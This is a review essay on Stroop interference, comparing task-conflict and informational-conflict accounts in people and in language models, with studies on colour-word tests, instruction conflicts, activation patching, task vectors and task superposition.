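These subtractions assume that delays add up and that "table" activates reading as strongly as "red" does. If colour words activate it more strongly, some of the 90 ms is task conflict. Even if the subtractions are valid, the 40 ms may have nothing to do with a second task.

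### The case against a competing task set

In *The loci of Stroop effects* (2021), Parris, Hasshim and colleagues called the evidence for task conflict strong. In 2023, largely the same group argued that it might not be necessary to assume that task sets compete. They accept that people need a task set for colour naming, since without one they would probably just read the word, but they doubt whether a word can activate another whole task set that the person didn't intend to use.

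People can do many things with a word, such as read it, define it or categorise it, so it is unclear why seeing one should activate only the task set for reading. It is also unclear what that task set would add. To recognise a string as word-like, people must already have begun to process its letters, using learned links between letters and sounds. If those links can produce a pronunciation by themselves, they may explain the interference without a competing task set.

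Parris and colleagues instead propose a *pronounceability cost*. On this account, people automatically start preparing to say any string they can pronounce, which delays preparing the name of the colour. "Table", "fanit" and "blue" would all cause this delay, but "xxxx" would not. The 40 ms in the worked example would then come from informational conflict between two pronunciations.

Word frequency is important to their case. Monsell and colleagues had treated the extra delay for rare words as small and barely reliable, but later studies found it repeatedly. On the alternative account, rare words delay the colour name more because they take longer to pronounce. The finding also counts against the Cohen model, which predicts that common words should interfere more because their links are stronger. Monsell and colleagues had suggested that a word occasionally escapes people's control, and that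 people deal with common words faster when this happens. Parris and colleagues think this special explanation is unnecessary.

They also consider the brain-imaging evidence weak. In one study, damage to part of the anterior cingulate cortex did not affect Stroop performance. In another, activity in the area did not differ between trial types when each type had its own block. Two of the three studies that first suggested conflict on congruent trials mixed those trials with neutral ones, so the activity may have reflected the mixing.

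Reverse facilitation is harder to explain without task conflict, but Parris and colleagues argue that the conditions that produce it may weaken control over processing a word's meaning and sound, as well as over the task of reading. If so, Goldfarb and Henik's manipulation did not isolate task conflict. Sachiko Kinoshita and colleagues found that a block consisting mostly of rows of # signs increased interference from word meanings, even when they used neutral words for comparison, though Parris and colleagues say this result needs replication.

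Some findings also fit the task conflict account poorly. When Goldfarb and Henik's cue restored control, people should have responded faster to congruent words than to letter strings, but they were still about 21 ms slower, a difference that was not significant. Reverse facilitation should also be greatest just after people change tasks, when the previous task is most likely to compete. Rogers and Monsell found this with letters and digits, but two later studies using Stroop-like tasks did not.

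Experiments disagree about how working memory load affects reverse facilitation. Kalanthroff and colleagues' model implies that a demanding memory task should increase it, and an earlier experiment by members of the group had found an effect of about 20 ms. But in Olga Entel and Joseph Tzelgov's experiment, reverse facilitation was about 50 ms when people had working memory to spare and disappeared when they didn't. Their result had stronger statistical support.

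Parris and colleagues describe their account as tentative, and it has serious problems. When the word is "blue" and the ink is blue, preparing to pronounce the word ought to help. They reply that facilitation tends to disappear in blocks made up mostly of neutral trials, but they do not explain why. Nonwords are another problem because people read them aloud more slowly than real words, yet both interfere about equally. Parris and colleagues suggest that nonwords are also easier to reject as irrelevant, and that the two effects cancel out. That is possible, but it makes the account less simple than it first appears.

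The accounts make different predictions for a block of mostly letter strings. Parris and colleagues expect more reverse facilitation for words that are harder to pronounce. They argue that the task conflict account predicts no such difference, because all the words activate the same task.

### Replies and newer evidence

Supporters of task conflict can point to tasks that do not involve words. Young children name the colours of familiar objects more slowly than those of abstract shapes, even when an object has its usual colour, as a yellow banana does. Links between letters and sounds cannot explain this, but interference from the objects' names might. In one study, objects that were easier to name did not interfere more, which resembles Monsell and colleagues' result with words. Parris and colleagues respond that part of this evidence came from only 28 pictures, and that failing to find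 a difference did not show there was none.

Pupil measurements may help separate task conflict from the preparation of a response. *Resting Stroop task* (2023) reports that pupils widened more for congruent words than for letter strings, even on trials that required no response. If people were not preparing to name a colour, a delay in preparing its name would not explain the difference. But words may be more arousing than letter strings or take more effort to process, so wider pupils do not necessarily indicate competition between tasks.

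Hershman, Keha and colleagues (2026), in *Irrelevant Task Difficulty Modulates the Emergence of Task Conflict*, tested what happens when the irrelevant task becomes harder. People saw coloured slices and pressed a key to report how many colours there were, from one to four. On some trials the slices also formed a number, which people had to ignore. The number was a digit in one experiment, a Hebrew number word in another, and in a third, a Hebrew number word with missing parts that people had to fill in mentally. On neutral trials, the slices did not form a number.

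| Irrelevant number | Congruent | Neutral | Incongruent | Congruent − neutral |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Digit | 585 ms | 596 ms | 637 ms | −11 ms |
| Number word | 605 ms | 602 ms | 640 ms | 3 ms |
| Partly hidden number word | 637 ms | 618 ms | 655 ms | 19 ms |

The digits produced ordinary facilitation, the partly hidden words produced reverse facilitation, and the clearly visible words produced no significant difference (3 ms). In a fourth experiment, people reported the numbers themselves, and they were fastest with digits and slowest with the partly hidden words. Hershman and colleagues conclude that task conflict comes in degrees and increases as the irrelevant task gets harder. People apparently don't ignore a word just because it is hard to read, although the researchers expect they would if it were hard enough.

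The difference between incongruent and congruent trials instead fell, from 52 ms for digits to 35 ms for visible words and 18 ms for partly hidden ones. The harder words therefore seem to have had less effect on which answer people favoured, while slowing even the congruent answers more. This supports the idea that the two kinds of conflict are distinct.

The result is weaker evidence that a whole task set is competing. If people process the irrelevant word automatically, a word that takes longer to process could delay the count for longer, much as a rare word delays colour naming on Parris and colleagues' account. The result also does not fit well with the original argument for task conflict, which was that ease of reading makes little difference. Supporters might answer that seeing a word activates the task of reading, and that the difficulty of reading it then determines how much effort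 that task takes.

Each of the three main experiments used different people, and the partly hidden words may have made the colours harder to count. Hershman and colleagues reply that overall response times did not differ reliably between the experiments. They had also found reverse facilitation with partly hidden words in an earlier colour-naming experiment, which used one colour per stimulus and required no counting.

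Response times in people have not settled whether whole task sets compete, so the same pattern in a language model would be just as ambiguous on its own.

### Competition and goal neglect

A person might also read the word because the instruction to name the colour has temporarily stopped guiding what they do. The psychologist John Duncan studied this as *goal neglect*, a failure to act on an instruction that someone understood and can still state. Parris, Bate and colleagues (2012) note in *Facilitating Goal-Oriented Behaviour in the Stroop Task* that Duncan and colleagues prevented it in patients by reminding them of the goal.

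Michael Kane and Randall Engle argued in 2003 that goal neglect causes part of Stroop interference and all of Stroop facilitation. If someone neglects the goal and reads the word "blue" in blue ink, they answer correctly and quickly, because reading is faster than colour naming. If the word is "red", they answer wrongly. Task conflict should slow people down in both cases, because they are trying to name the colour while the task of reading competes. Congruent trials, in which the word matches the ink, are therefore especially useful for telling the two apart, since complete neglect should make responses faster and task conflict should make them slower.

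Kane and Engle also allowed for milder lapses, in which people eventually name the right colour but take longer. The 2012 study tested whether strengthening the goal would reduce interference. Its 48 participants briefly saw a word before each trial, which was about speed (such as "fast" or "hurry") in half of the trials and unrelated in the other half. Interference was 47 ms after the unrelated words and 8 ms after the words about speed.

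The words about speed made responses to incongruent words 24 ms faster, but they made responses to congruent words 13 ms slower and those to neutral words 15 ms slower. Kane and Engle's account predicts slower congruent responses if people were reading by accident less often. But it also predicts less facilitation, which hardly changed because responses to neutral words slowed too. Since the words referred to speed rather than colour, it is uncertain exactly which goal they strengthened.

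Neglect and competition can be difficult to separate in practice. In 1999, Ritske De Jong and colleagues found that a short pause between trials reduced the Stroop effect, which they attributed to less goal neglect. Parris used a similar pause in 2014 and interpreted the result as less task conflict. They could both be right, because in Kalanthroff and colleagues' model, reading becomes active enough to compete only when preparation for colour naming is weak. Partial neglect would then cause competition, while complete neglect would leave reading with little to compete against.

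A reminder could therefore help in either case, by restoring a neglected goal or by strengthening one of two competing tasks. The type of failure may be more informative than whether a reminder helps. In the 2012 study, people answered incorrectly on only 3.9 per cent of trials, and the evidence for task conflict is likewise mainly delays before correct answers. A model that replies in prose when the developer asked for JSON has made an error, which on the surface looks more like goal neglect.

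## Stroop tests given to language models

Researchers have given language models many versions of the Stroop task. Like people, most models make more mistakes when the word and the colour disagree. Those mistakes could come from competing tasks or competing answers, and some may come from misreading the picture or misunderstanding the instruction.

### Colour labels in place of ink

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison, compared 54 models' results on text versions of 13 psychological tasks with published data from people. All the models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters, and they ranged from 0.36 to 141 billion parameters. Because plain text has no ink colour, the Stroop prompts gave the model a word and a separate colour label, and the model had to report the label and ignore the word.

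| | Correct, congruent | Correct, incongruent | Answered with the word, incongruent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 54 models | 92.6% | 55.5% | 37.6% |
| People | 97.6% | 92.5% | 4.2% |

Conflict lowered accuracy by 37 percentage points in the models and by only 5 in people. About 85 per cent of the models' errors on incongruent trials were repetitions of the word, so the models were not just guessing. For people the figure was about 56 per cent.

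Most of the gap disappeared in the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters. Hou and colleagues give two figures for the remaining excess, 4.3 and 8.9 points, compared with 32 points for all 54 models. Only three or four of the nine did worse than people on this measure, and the uncertainty range for the 4.3-point figure includes zero.

Replacing ink with a text label changes the task considerably, because the language model only has to pick the right one of two words and repeat it. The Cohen model relies on a difference in practice between reading words and naming colours, which may not apply when both are text. A language model that repeats the wrong word may have misinterpreted which one counts as the colour.

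High accuracy on congruent trials can't rule that out, because a model that always repeated the word would get every congruent trial right. Hou and colleagues also didn't give the text version to people, so they can't say how much of the gap comes from the adaptation. The design has only congruent and incongruent trials, so it can't separate task conflict from informational conflict.

In their flanker task, the model is asked to report the direction of a central arrow and ignore the symbols on either side. Arrows pointing the other way suggest a different answer but not a different task, so the interference they cause should be informational. Among the 18 models that beat chance on congruent flanker trials, conflict lowered performance by 32 points more than it did in people. In the Stroop task, the difference was 35 points among the 51 models that beat chance. The two groups of models differ,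 but the size of the Stroop effect is not enough to show that a second task was competing.

### Long lists of coloured words

Images of coloured words are closer to the original test. In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) gave models images of word lists and asked them either to read the words or to name the ink colours. *PNAS Nexus* published the full study in June 2026.

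With short lists the models behaved much like people, but their accuracy on incongruent words fell sharply as the lists grew. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, named 91 per cent of the colours correctly in lists of five words, 57 per cent with ten, 22 per cent with twenty and 15 per cent with forty. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet named 76 per cent correctly with twenty words but only 24 per cent with forty. People stay at around 95 per cent even in tests that last up to an hour.

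A model might do badly on a long list because it can't see the colours properly or loses its place. *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) describes a control for this, in which some lists contained strings of Xs in coloured ink. The models named those colours almost perfectly, and they also kept reading words accurately. Misread images are therefore unlikely to explain most of the failure.

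The models did even worse when a list mixed matching and mismatched words. *AI fails classic attention test*, in PNAS Nexus, reports that accuracy on the mismatched words fell to nearly zero. Guessing would have scored higher, so the models must have been reading the words instead of naming their colours, possibly because a matching word has the same answer either way. Once a model starts reading, the matching words don't reveal the mistake, and its own earlier answers may make it more likely to continue.

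This resembles the complete goal neglect that Kane and Engle described, in which people answer congruent trials correctly because they are reading. But if reading had simply replaced colour naming, the models should have read out any word, and they did better on lists containing neutral, office-related words than on those containing mismatched colour words. A word apparently interfered more when it was also a possible answer, which suggests informational conflict. Task conflict remains possible, since Parris has suggested that colour words activate reading more strongly because they are possible answers.

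The PNAS Nexus paper also describes a conversation from January 2025 in which the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a picture of ten colour words printed in mismatched colours, without any instructions. The model recognised the Stroop test and matched the words with colours, but got only seven of the ten right. This only loosely resembles goal neglect, because nobody had told the model to name the colours. One list of ten words is also very little evidence.

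In September 2025, the researchers ran a smaller test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. TechRadar reports that these models did only slightly better than the older ones. All three are now old too, so the results are a poor guide to current models. In its "Thinking" mode, GPT-5 could write and run a program that identified the colours without error.

Patel told Dolan that using code avoids the test, much as a person could avoid it by blurring their vision so they can't read the words. That objection is reasonable if the test is meant to measure how well a model suppresses reading, but the program still solves the problem for a developer who only wants the colours.

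Patel and colleagues attribute the failure to the transformer architecture, which has no explicit mechanism for prioritising one task over another, but the behavioural results do not establish this cause. Patel accepts that more training data could probably make models reliable on longer lists, although he regards this as learning one task rather than general control.

### Larger models and different wordings

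On single images, larger models often overcome the conflict without any special mechanism. In *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 47 vision-language models, which accept both images and text. Their 4,410 questions covered the Stroop and flanker tasks and more realistic conflicts, such as a photograph of a tennis racket with the label "skateboard".

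Average accuracy was 85 per cent on congruent questions and 57 per cent on incongruent ones, excluding a set of deliberately harder versions. On the ordinary Stroop and flanker tasks, the larger models did about equally well on congruent and incongruent questions. The "computation" in the paper's title refers to the number of parameters, so the larger models did not necessarily spend longer on a question.

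The harder versions added a second conflict to each question. Small models performed at chance throughout, while larger ones did better than chance on congruent questions and worse than chance on incongruent ones. Wang and colleagues compare this with people under time pressure, who can only guess when they have to answer almost immediately. With slightly more time, people are drawn to the wrong answer, and with more time still, they overcome the conflict.

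The parallel is interesting, but it treats differences between models as if they were changes over time in one person, and large and small models may differ in training as well as size. Performance below chance shows that the irrelevant feature influences the answer, but not whether it activates a second task or only a second answer. Again, there were no neutral trials to help distinguish the two.

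CLIP, a simpler model that measures how well a caption matches an image, produces much of the same pattern without doing any task. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, showed it colour words in mismatched ink and compared captions such as "The text is written in red color" for ten colours. CLIP chose the right ink colour only about 20 per cent of the time, but when the captions named the word instead, it was right 97.8 per cent of the time.

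CLIP processes the image separately from the captions, so the captions can't influence how it encodes the image. It has no instruction to follow and therefore no task set for naming colours. When Teker and colleagues scrambled the letters to make a nonword, about 78 per cent of CLIP's choices matched the ink colour. They also found that CLIP's internal representation of an image depends more on the word than on the ink colour. Such an imbalance could cause Stroop errors in a larger model with a similar image encoder, without any competition between tasks.

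Teker and colleagues also tested six models that write answers, using the question "What color is the word in this image?" They deliberately chose a question that could refer to either the ink or the colour that the word names. This ambiguity makes the errors hard to interpret, because a model that answers "red" to the word "red" in blue ink may have taken the question to be about the named colour.

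They then gave one of the six, Qwen2-VL-7B, clearer instructions. It was right on 31.1 per cent of incongruent images when told to ignore the written word and give only the ink colour, and on 60.0 per cent when just asked for the ink colour of the text. With other wordings, results ranged from 24 to 97 per cent. The researchers suggest that mentioning the word may have drawn the model's attention to it.

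This range makes it unlikely that the model was unable to name the colours. It also fits the competition account better than a fixed aim of reading words, because a change of wording should not remove a fixed aim. The model may instead have misunderstood the instruction. Asking it to restate the instruction in its own words before each answer would help to rule that out, although the restatement might also act as a reminder.

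Clear instructions may also work less well when the model has to read them from the image. *What Color Is the Text?* (2025) put the question in the image with the coloured word, and concluded that multimodal models had not truly overcome the Stroop effect despite their progress on other colour tests.

Written reasoning is another way to give a model more computation. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *Strong Memory, Weak Control* that it improved results on a flanker task with letters, but not on a card-sorting test in which the model had to work out a rule from feedback and notice when the rule changed. Reasoning may therefore help a model choose between two visible answers more than it helps the model keep track of which task to do, though the study tested only two reasoning models.

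### Interference without a wrong answer

When a language model answers directly, it uses the same layers for each token whether the question is easy or hard, so it has no equivalent of the delays people show. Log-probabilities are a reasonable substitute for response times. For example, *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which looks at how one conflict affects the next, scores models by the log-probability of the correct colour.

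Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, used log-probabilities to study conflicts over the meaning of words. One prompt contains a glossary that defines "doctor" as "forest". It then asks for a word related to "doctor", using only the glossary. The right answer is "forest", but the usual meaning of "doctor" suggests "hospital". Wang measured the margin between them:

S = log P(forest) − log P(hospital)

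A neutral prompt replaces "doctor" with "class" in both the definition and the question. "Forest" is still the right answer, and "hospital" is still the rival, but the word in the question no longer has a strong association with hospitals. The difference between the two margins is the interference. For Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model, it was:

16.78 − 8.03 = 8.75

These are natural logarithms, so "forest" was about 19 million times as likely as "hospital" in the neutral prompt and about 3,000 times as likely in the conflicting one. A test that recorded only which word was more likely would have missed the interference, because "forest" was more likely in both prompts.

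The "doctor" example is extreme. Across 176 familiar words, average interference in the 11 models ranged from 1.31 to 2.71. Interference was smaller in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones after Wang allowed for other differences.

Wang also measured how strong the usual association was by asking for a word related to "doctor" without giving a definition. The more a model preferred "hospital" to "forest" here, the more interference it generally showed later. Each extra unit of preference, on the same logarithmic scale, went with about 0.11 more units of interference. The relationship held when the new meaning was arbitrary, another ordinary sense of the word (such as "jaguar" for a car), or a technical term, but not when the prompt defined a word as its opposite, such as "small" as "big".

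This is the pattern expected from informational conflict. The model must give a related word in both prompts, so the task stays the same and only the answers compete. A stronger link to the wrong answer then causes more interference. The prompts with opposites didn't introduce a second task either, so their result shouldn't be taken as a sign of task conflict. Monsell and colleagues interpreted their result with rare words that way. Wang also worded the question differently for opposites, asking for a synonym instead of a related word.

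Wang then used activation patching on five small models to find out which activations could remove the interference. These experiments used only the prompts with opposites. If a prompt defines "small" as "big" and then asks for a synonym of "small", the right answer is "big" and the rival is "tiny". Wang copied activations from the neutral prompt at three positions: "small" in the definition, "big" in the definition, and "small" in the question. The measure of success was:

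R = (patched margin − conflict margin) / (neutral margin − conflict margin)

R is 0 when the patch does not change the margin and 1 when it removes all the interference. Patching all three positions gave average R values between 0.92 and 1.06 in the five models. At the same layers, patching the best pair of positions gave values between 0.59 and 0.89.

Some of this recovery is unsurprising. The two prompts have different words at the positions of "small", so patching those positions in an early layer is almost the same as changing the word. But "big" appears in both prompts, and only its context differs. When Wang took the activation for "big" from an unrelated item and kept the other two patches, recovery fell in all 142 cases, and average recovery became negative in every model.

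The unrelated activation still lowered the model's score for the familiar answer, "tiny", but it lowered the score for the new answer, "big", by more. Restoring the margin therefore required preserving support for the new answer as well as weakening the familiar one. However, the unrelated items usually had a different new meaning, so the patch may simply have inserted information about the wrong word. A better control would use another item with the same new meaning.

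The patching experiment goes further than the accuracy tests because it changes the activations and measures the effect. But it explains only how two answers compete within a single task.

### The usual task against the requested one

A conflict between whole tasks requires an instruction that changes what the model should do with the same material. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, come closest to creating such a conflict. They tested five sizes of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model family, on three familiar kinds of question. They sometimes asked for the correct answer and sometimes asked the model to choose an incorrect multiple-choice option, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or return twice the answer to an arithmetic problem.

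They counted failures only on questions that the model had answered correctly under the ordinary instruction:

failure rate = P(gives the usual answer when told not to | gave it correctly when asked)

This avoids mistaking ignorance for obedience, since a model that doesn't know the right option will often choose a wrong one regardless of the instruction. The table gives failure rates for one dataset of each kind, averaged over three wordings of each instruction.

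| Instruction and dataset | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Choose a wrong option (RACE-Middle) | 96% | 98% | 81% | 25% | 4% |
| Give the opposite sentiment (FinancialPhraseBank) | 98% | 94% | 33% | 57% | 2% |
| Double the answer (MultiArith) | 61% | 22% | 20% | 5% | 18% |

The smallest models gave the usual answer to the first two kinds of question almost every time. The largest mostly did as instructed, but improvement with size was uneven. On MultiArith, the 27-billion-parameter model solved 97 per cent of the problems when asked normally, yet it failed to double the answer more often than the 9-billion-parameter model did. The figures for the two smallest models on that dataset mean little, because those models solved fewer than a tenth of its 180 problems even when asked normally.

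These failures look more like task conflict than Wang's results do. The model handles questions in its usual way instead of the way the prompt requests, and it does this across many different questions, so no single pair of answers can be responsible. In the middle-sized models, the failures also depended heavily on wording. On FinancialPhraseBank, the 9-billion-parameter model's results varied so much that it must have failed less than a tenth of the time with at least one wording and more than four fifths of the time with another.

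This test differs from the Stroop task, however, because the usual task is a step in the requested one. A model has to work out an answer before doubling it, whereas people can name the colour of a word without reading it. A model that returns 14 instead of 28 may have started the right task and stopped too early, without any competition from a separate task.

The model may also have been unable to do the extra step. Farajidizaji and Raina turned off written reasoning, and for multiple-choice and sentiment questions they took the answer from the model's scores for the next token. A small model therefore had to find the right answer and reject it without writing anything down. Farajidizaji and Raina showed that the models could do the usual task, but did not show that the models could do the extra step on its own. They could have checked this by telling the model that a text is positive and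 asking for the opposite label, or by giving it a number to double.

The failure rate also has a different baseline for each task, so a rate of 25 per cent is not equally good in all three. A model choosing at random would give the usual answer a quarter of the time on a four-option multiple-choice test and half the time on a two-option sentiment test. In arithmetic, any number other than the usual answer counts as avoiding the failure, even if it isn't twice that answer.

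The wrong-objective account could also explain the smaller models' behaviour. In most training examples, the correct answer is also the one the user asked for, much as the coin in CoinRun was always at the end of the level. A model could have learned to give correct answers whatever the instruction. But such a fixed aim doesn't easily explain why rewording the request would change the result so much.

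Every unusual instruction in the three tasks normally requires a different answer from the usual one, so the study has no real set of congruent trials. Arithmetic problems whose answer is zero would provide some, because an instruction to double the answer would still give zero. If that instruction made a model less confident of "0", the cause could not be conflicting answers, but it could be the difficulty of the extra step. The experiment would therefore also need an equally demanding instruction that doesn't compete with the usual task.

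### Comparing congruent words with a baseline that has no words

Nobody appears to have tested a language model for reverse facilitation, which is a slower response to congruent words than to letter strings. Patel and colleagues used both congruent words and strings of Xs, but the models were so accurate on both that their scores could hardly show a difference. Teker and colleagues tested CLIP on congruent words and scrambled nonwords. It was always right on the congruent words and chose the ink colour for about 78 per cent of the nonwords. This is ordinary facilitation, but CLIP receives no instruction that could compete with reading.

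A proper test would use a vision-language model whose probabilities are available. In each trial, the model would see one item in coloured ink and be clearly instructed to name the colour in one word. For blue ink, the items would be "blue", "red", "table", "xxxx" and a plain coloured bar. The bar is necessary because a language model, unlike a person, may treat "xxxx" as text that is as easy to copy as "table".

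The items should have the same area of colour, and the researcher should check that the model can name the colour of each type of item when the task has no other difficulty. Otherwise the model might do worse on a thin line of letters than on a solid bar because the letters' colour is harder to see.

The choice of measure matters as well. In Kalanthroff and colleagues' model, task conflict inhibits every possible response. A language model calculates the probability of token i from its scores z as follows:

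P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If conflict lowered the scores of all the colour names by the same amount, a margin between two of them, such as Wang's between "blue" and "red", would not change. Researchers should therefore also measure the total probability of all the colour names compared with everything else the model might write.

People show reverse facilitation mainly when their control over the task is weak, so the test should include conditions that weaken the instruction. The researcher could put a long unrelated passage between the instruction and the image, or show mostly bars so that words are rare. The possible explanations lead to different predictions about the log-probability of the right colour:

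| Explanation | "blue" in blue ink, compared with a bar | "table" in blue ink, compared with a bar |
|---|---|---|
| Only particular answers compete | Higher | About the same |
| Tasks compete and inhibit all answers | Lower when the instruction is weak | Lower |
| Reading has replaced colour naming | Usually higher | Much lower, because the model writes "table" |

The congruent word is the critical case. If "blue" had a lower log-probability as the answer to the congruent word than to the bar, the difference would be hard to explain as a conflict between answers, because reading the word and naming its color both lead to "blue". Before attributing the difference to task conflict, the researcher would still have to show that it depends on the word being readable, for example by comparing the word with the same letters rearranged into an unreadable shape.

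Finding no such effect would be harder to interpret, because two tasks could be active in the model without inhibiting the answers. On a congruent trial, both would then make "blue" more likely. To detect that, a researcher would have to check the model's activations for a representation of the reading task while it names the colour.

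## Several tasks active at once inside a model

A researcher needs to know what one task looks like in a model's activations before looking for a second. Most of the evidence comes from *in-context learning*, in which a model learns a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model can answer "Yellow" without being told to name a colour.

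Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that a single activation can carry much of such a task. They isolated it as follows:

1. Write a prompt with several examples of the task, but end it with a stand-in query, such as "Plum →".
2. Run the model and save the activation at the last arrow, at one of the middle layers. This is the *task vector*.
3. Run the model on "Corn →" alone, without any examples, and overwrite the activation at the arrow with the saved vector.

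The stand-in matters because a vector saved after "Corn" might just contain the answer "Yellow". Hendel and colleagues tested the method on 18 simple tasks with one-token answers, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital. The models kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy they had with the examples in the prompt. Without the examples or the vector, their accuracy was only 10 to 20 per cent.

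The researchers then gave a model examples of one task and inserted the vector of another.

| Task in the examples | Task of the inserted vector | Accuracy on the examples' task, nothing inserted | Accuracy on the vector's task, vector inserted |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Next letter of the alphabet | Upper case | 92% | 77% |
| Last item in a list | First item in a list | 95% | 78% |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

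The output mostly followed the inserted vector, but the insertion also put the examples' task at a disadvantage by overwriting the activation that would have carried it. Later layers could still use the examples themselves, and Hendel and colleagues say this may have lowered the 77 and 78 per cent figures somewhat. Checking this would require inserting the same vectors without the conflicting examples and counting how many of the errors were correct answers to the examples' task.

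Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer small enough for them to trace its whole computation. Each training sequence followed one of a fixed set of statistical rules. When they inserted the task vector from a rule B sequence into a rule A sequence, the network predicted the next item by rule B.

### Instructions, examples and the moment before an answer

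In the JSON case, the two tasks come from written instructions rather than examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared instructions with examples in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, using a method that Eric Todd and colleagues had developed for examples. The method works with *attention heads*, the parallel units that make up each layer's attention. Each head draws on earlier positions in its own way.

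The researcher averages a head's output over many prompts for one task, then substitutes this average for the head's output on a prompt whose examples have shuffled answers and so don't show the task. If the right answer becomes more likely, the head probably carries information about the task. The sum of the averages from the most effective heads is a *function vector*, which the researcher adds to the model's activations instead of overwriting them. For tasks given as instructions, Davidson and colleagues replaced the shuffled examples with text unrelated to the task.

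Researchers used about 50 tasks to identify the 20 most effective heads for examples and the 20 most effective for instructions. The two lists shared seven heads in 3-billion-parameter Llama models and only four in 8-billion-parameter ones. Adding both function vectors usually raised accuracy more than adding one, and the researchers saw no sign of interference. But both vectors represented the same task, so there was little reason for them to conflict.

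In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found much more overlap, 73 per cent on average, by looking for a different kind of head. They converted each head's output into words and kept the heads whose words described the task, such as "opposite" for a prompt about antonyms. The threshold was fairly low, since a head qualified if at least one of its top ten words described the task in at least a tenth of the prompts. The two studies are compatible if instructions and examples activate some of the same heads but also rely on separate ones.

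These heads were more active in prompts that the model answered correctly, and amplifying them corrected some of its wrong answers. When asked who made the Bluesmobile, a car in a film, the model sometimes answered "The Blues Brothers", the film's title, instead of "Dodge". Yang and colleagues attribute this error to a task signal too weak to overcome ordinary word association. This resembles goal neglect more than a conflict between two tasks. They trace other failures to a competing task, as when ambiguous examples led the model to name a product's country instead of its producer. If the examples really were ambiguous, though, activating both tasks was reasonable.

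In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 models lists of questions and answers. After the first full example, a probe could identify the task almost perfectly from any of the formatting tokens, such as the colons and line breaks. But the activations that could make the model do the task in another prompt appeared almost only at the colon just before an answer. When an answer had several parts, each requiring a different task, the activations at that colon covered only the first part. Representations of the later tasks formed at the commas before their own answers.

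A researcher using a probe could therefore detect two tasks in a model well before either could control the output. Failing to find a task vector also doesn't prove that the model isn't representing the task. Li and colleagues tested 14 simple tasks, and for two counting tasks the vector recovered less than half of the models' usual accuracy, even after 32 examples. The models could do these tasks, so they presumably represented them in a way that a single activation doesn't capture.

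### Probability spread over several tasks

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, mixed examples of different tasks in one prompt. In one experiment, some examples gave the answer to an addition problem in digits, while others wrote it out in English, French or Spanish. The researchers gave three large models of the time 20 examples of each kind in random order, followed by a new problem such as 91 + 83. A model typically gave appreciable probability to the answers for at least two of the tasks.

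Xiong and colleagues call this *task superposition*, and describe it with a formula that they acknowledge is a simplification:

P(output | prompt) ≈ Σ P(output | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

The sum runs over all possible tasks. For each task, the first factor is the probability of the output if the model were doing only that task, and the second is the weight the model gives the task after processing the prompt.

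Suppose a prompt lists ten countries with their capitals and ten others with their continents, in random order, and ends with "France". If the model gives each task a weight of 0.5 and can do both perfectly, the formula gives:

P(Paris) = (1 × 0.5) + (0 × 0.5) = 0.5

P(Europe) = (0 × 0.5) + (1 × 0.5) = 0.5

A program that samples from these probabilities will return "Europe" half the time. If the user wanted the capital, half the answers are wrong, even though the model can name the capital and has no general goal of naming continents. If "Europe" has a slight advantage, a program that always picks the most likely token will return it every time. The same nearly even mixture can look like random error or a steady preference, depending on how the program picks tokens.

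The large models divided their probability less evenly. On one of the addition prompts, the four answers had probabilities of 0.52, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.11, although each format had the same number of examples. In a set of tasks about countries, GPT-3.5 strongly favoured naming the capital. The weight a model gives each task evidently depends on what the model learned in training as well as on the prompt.

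A small GPT-2 model that Xiong and colleagues trained from scratch followed the examples much more closely. It learned eight tasks, each returning the character at a different position in an eight-character string. Every training prompt contained only one task. The researchers then tested the model on prompts that mixed examples of returning the second character with examples of returning the sixth. With equal numbers of each, the two answers had probabilities of roughly 0.5, and these probabilities changed with the proportion of examples.

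After the first token of a reply, models tend to continue with only one of the active tasks, a tendency Xiong and colleagues call generation collapse. A reply that starts with an opening brace will probably continue as JSON, and one that starts with "The" will probably continue as prose, even if the two openings were almost equally likely.

Xiong and colleagues also found signs of the mixture in the activations of Llama-3 8B. Task vectors from mixed prompts lay between the vectors of the separate tasks, at points that roughly matched the proportions of the examples. To test whether such a blend could produce the mixed output, the researchers made one artificially:

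V = λV₁ + (1 − λ)V₂

V is a blend of two tasks' vectors, V₁ and V₂, and λ sets the proportion of V₁. Inserting V spread the probability over both tasks' answers. However, the probabilities followed λ less closely than they followed the proportion of each task's examples in a real prompt, and more of the probability went to irrelevant answers than with a real prompt. Blending the vectors is apparently enough to produce superposition, but it does not fully explain what happens with a mixed prompt.

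### Mixtures that reflect uncertainty

Both tasks are active in these experiments, but the mixed output isn't necessarily a mistake. If the answer after "France" is equally likely to be a capital or a continent, the best prediction gives each a probability of 0.5. In pretraining, the penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With even probabilities, the average penalty is ln 2, about 0.69. A model that gave "Paris" 0.9 and "Europe" 0.1 would do better when the answer was "Paris" but much worse when it was "Europe", for an average of 1.20.

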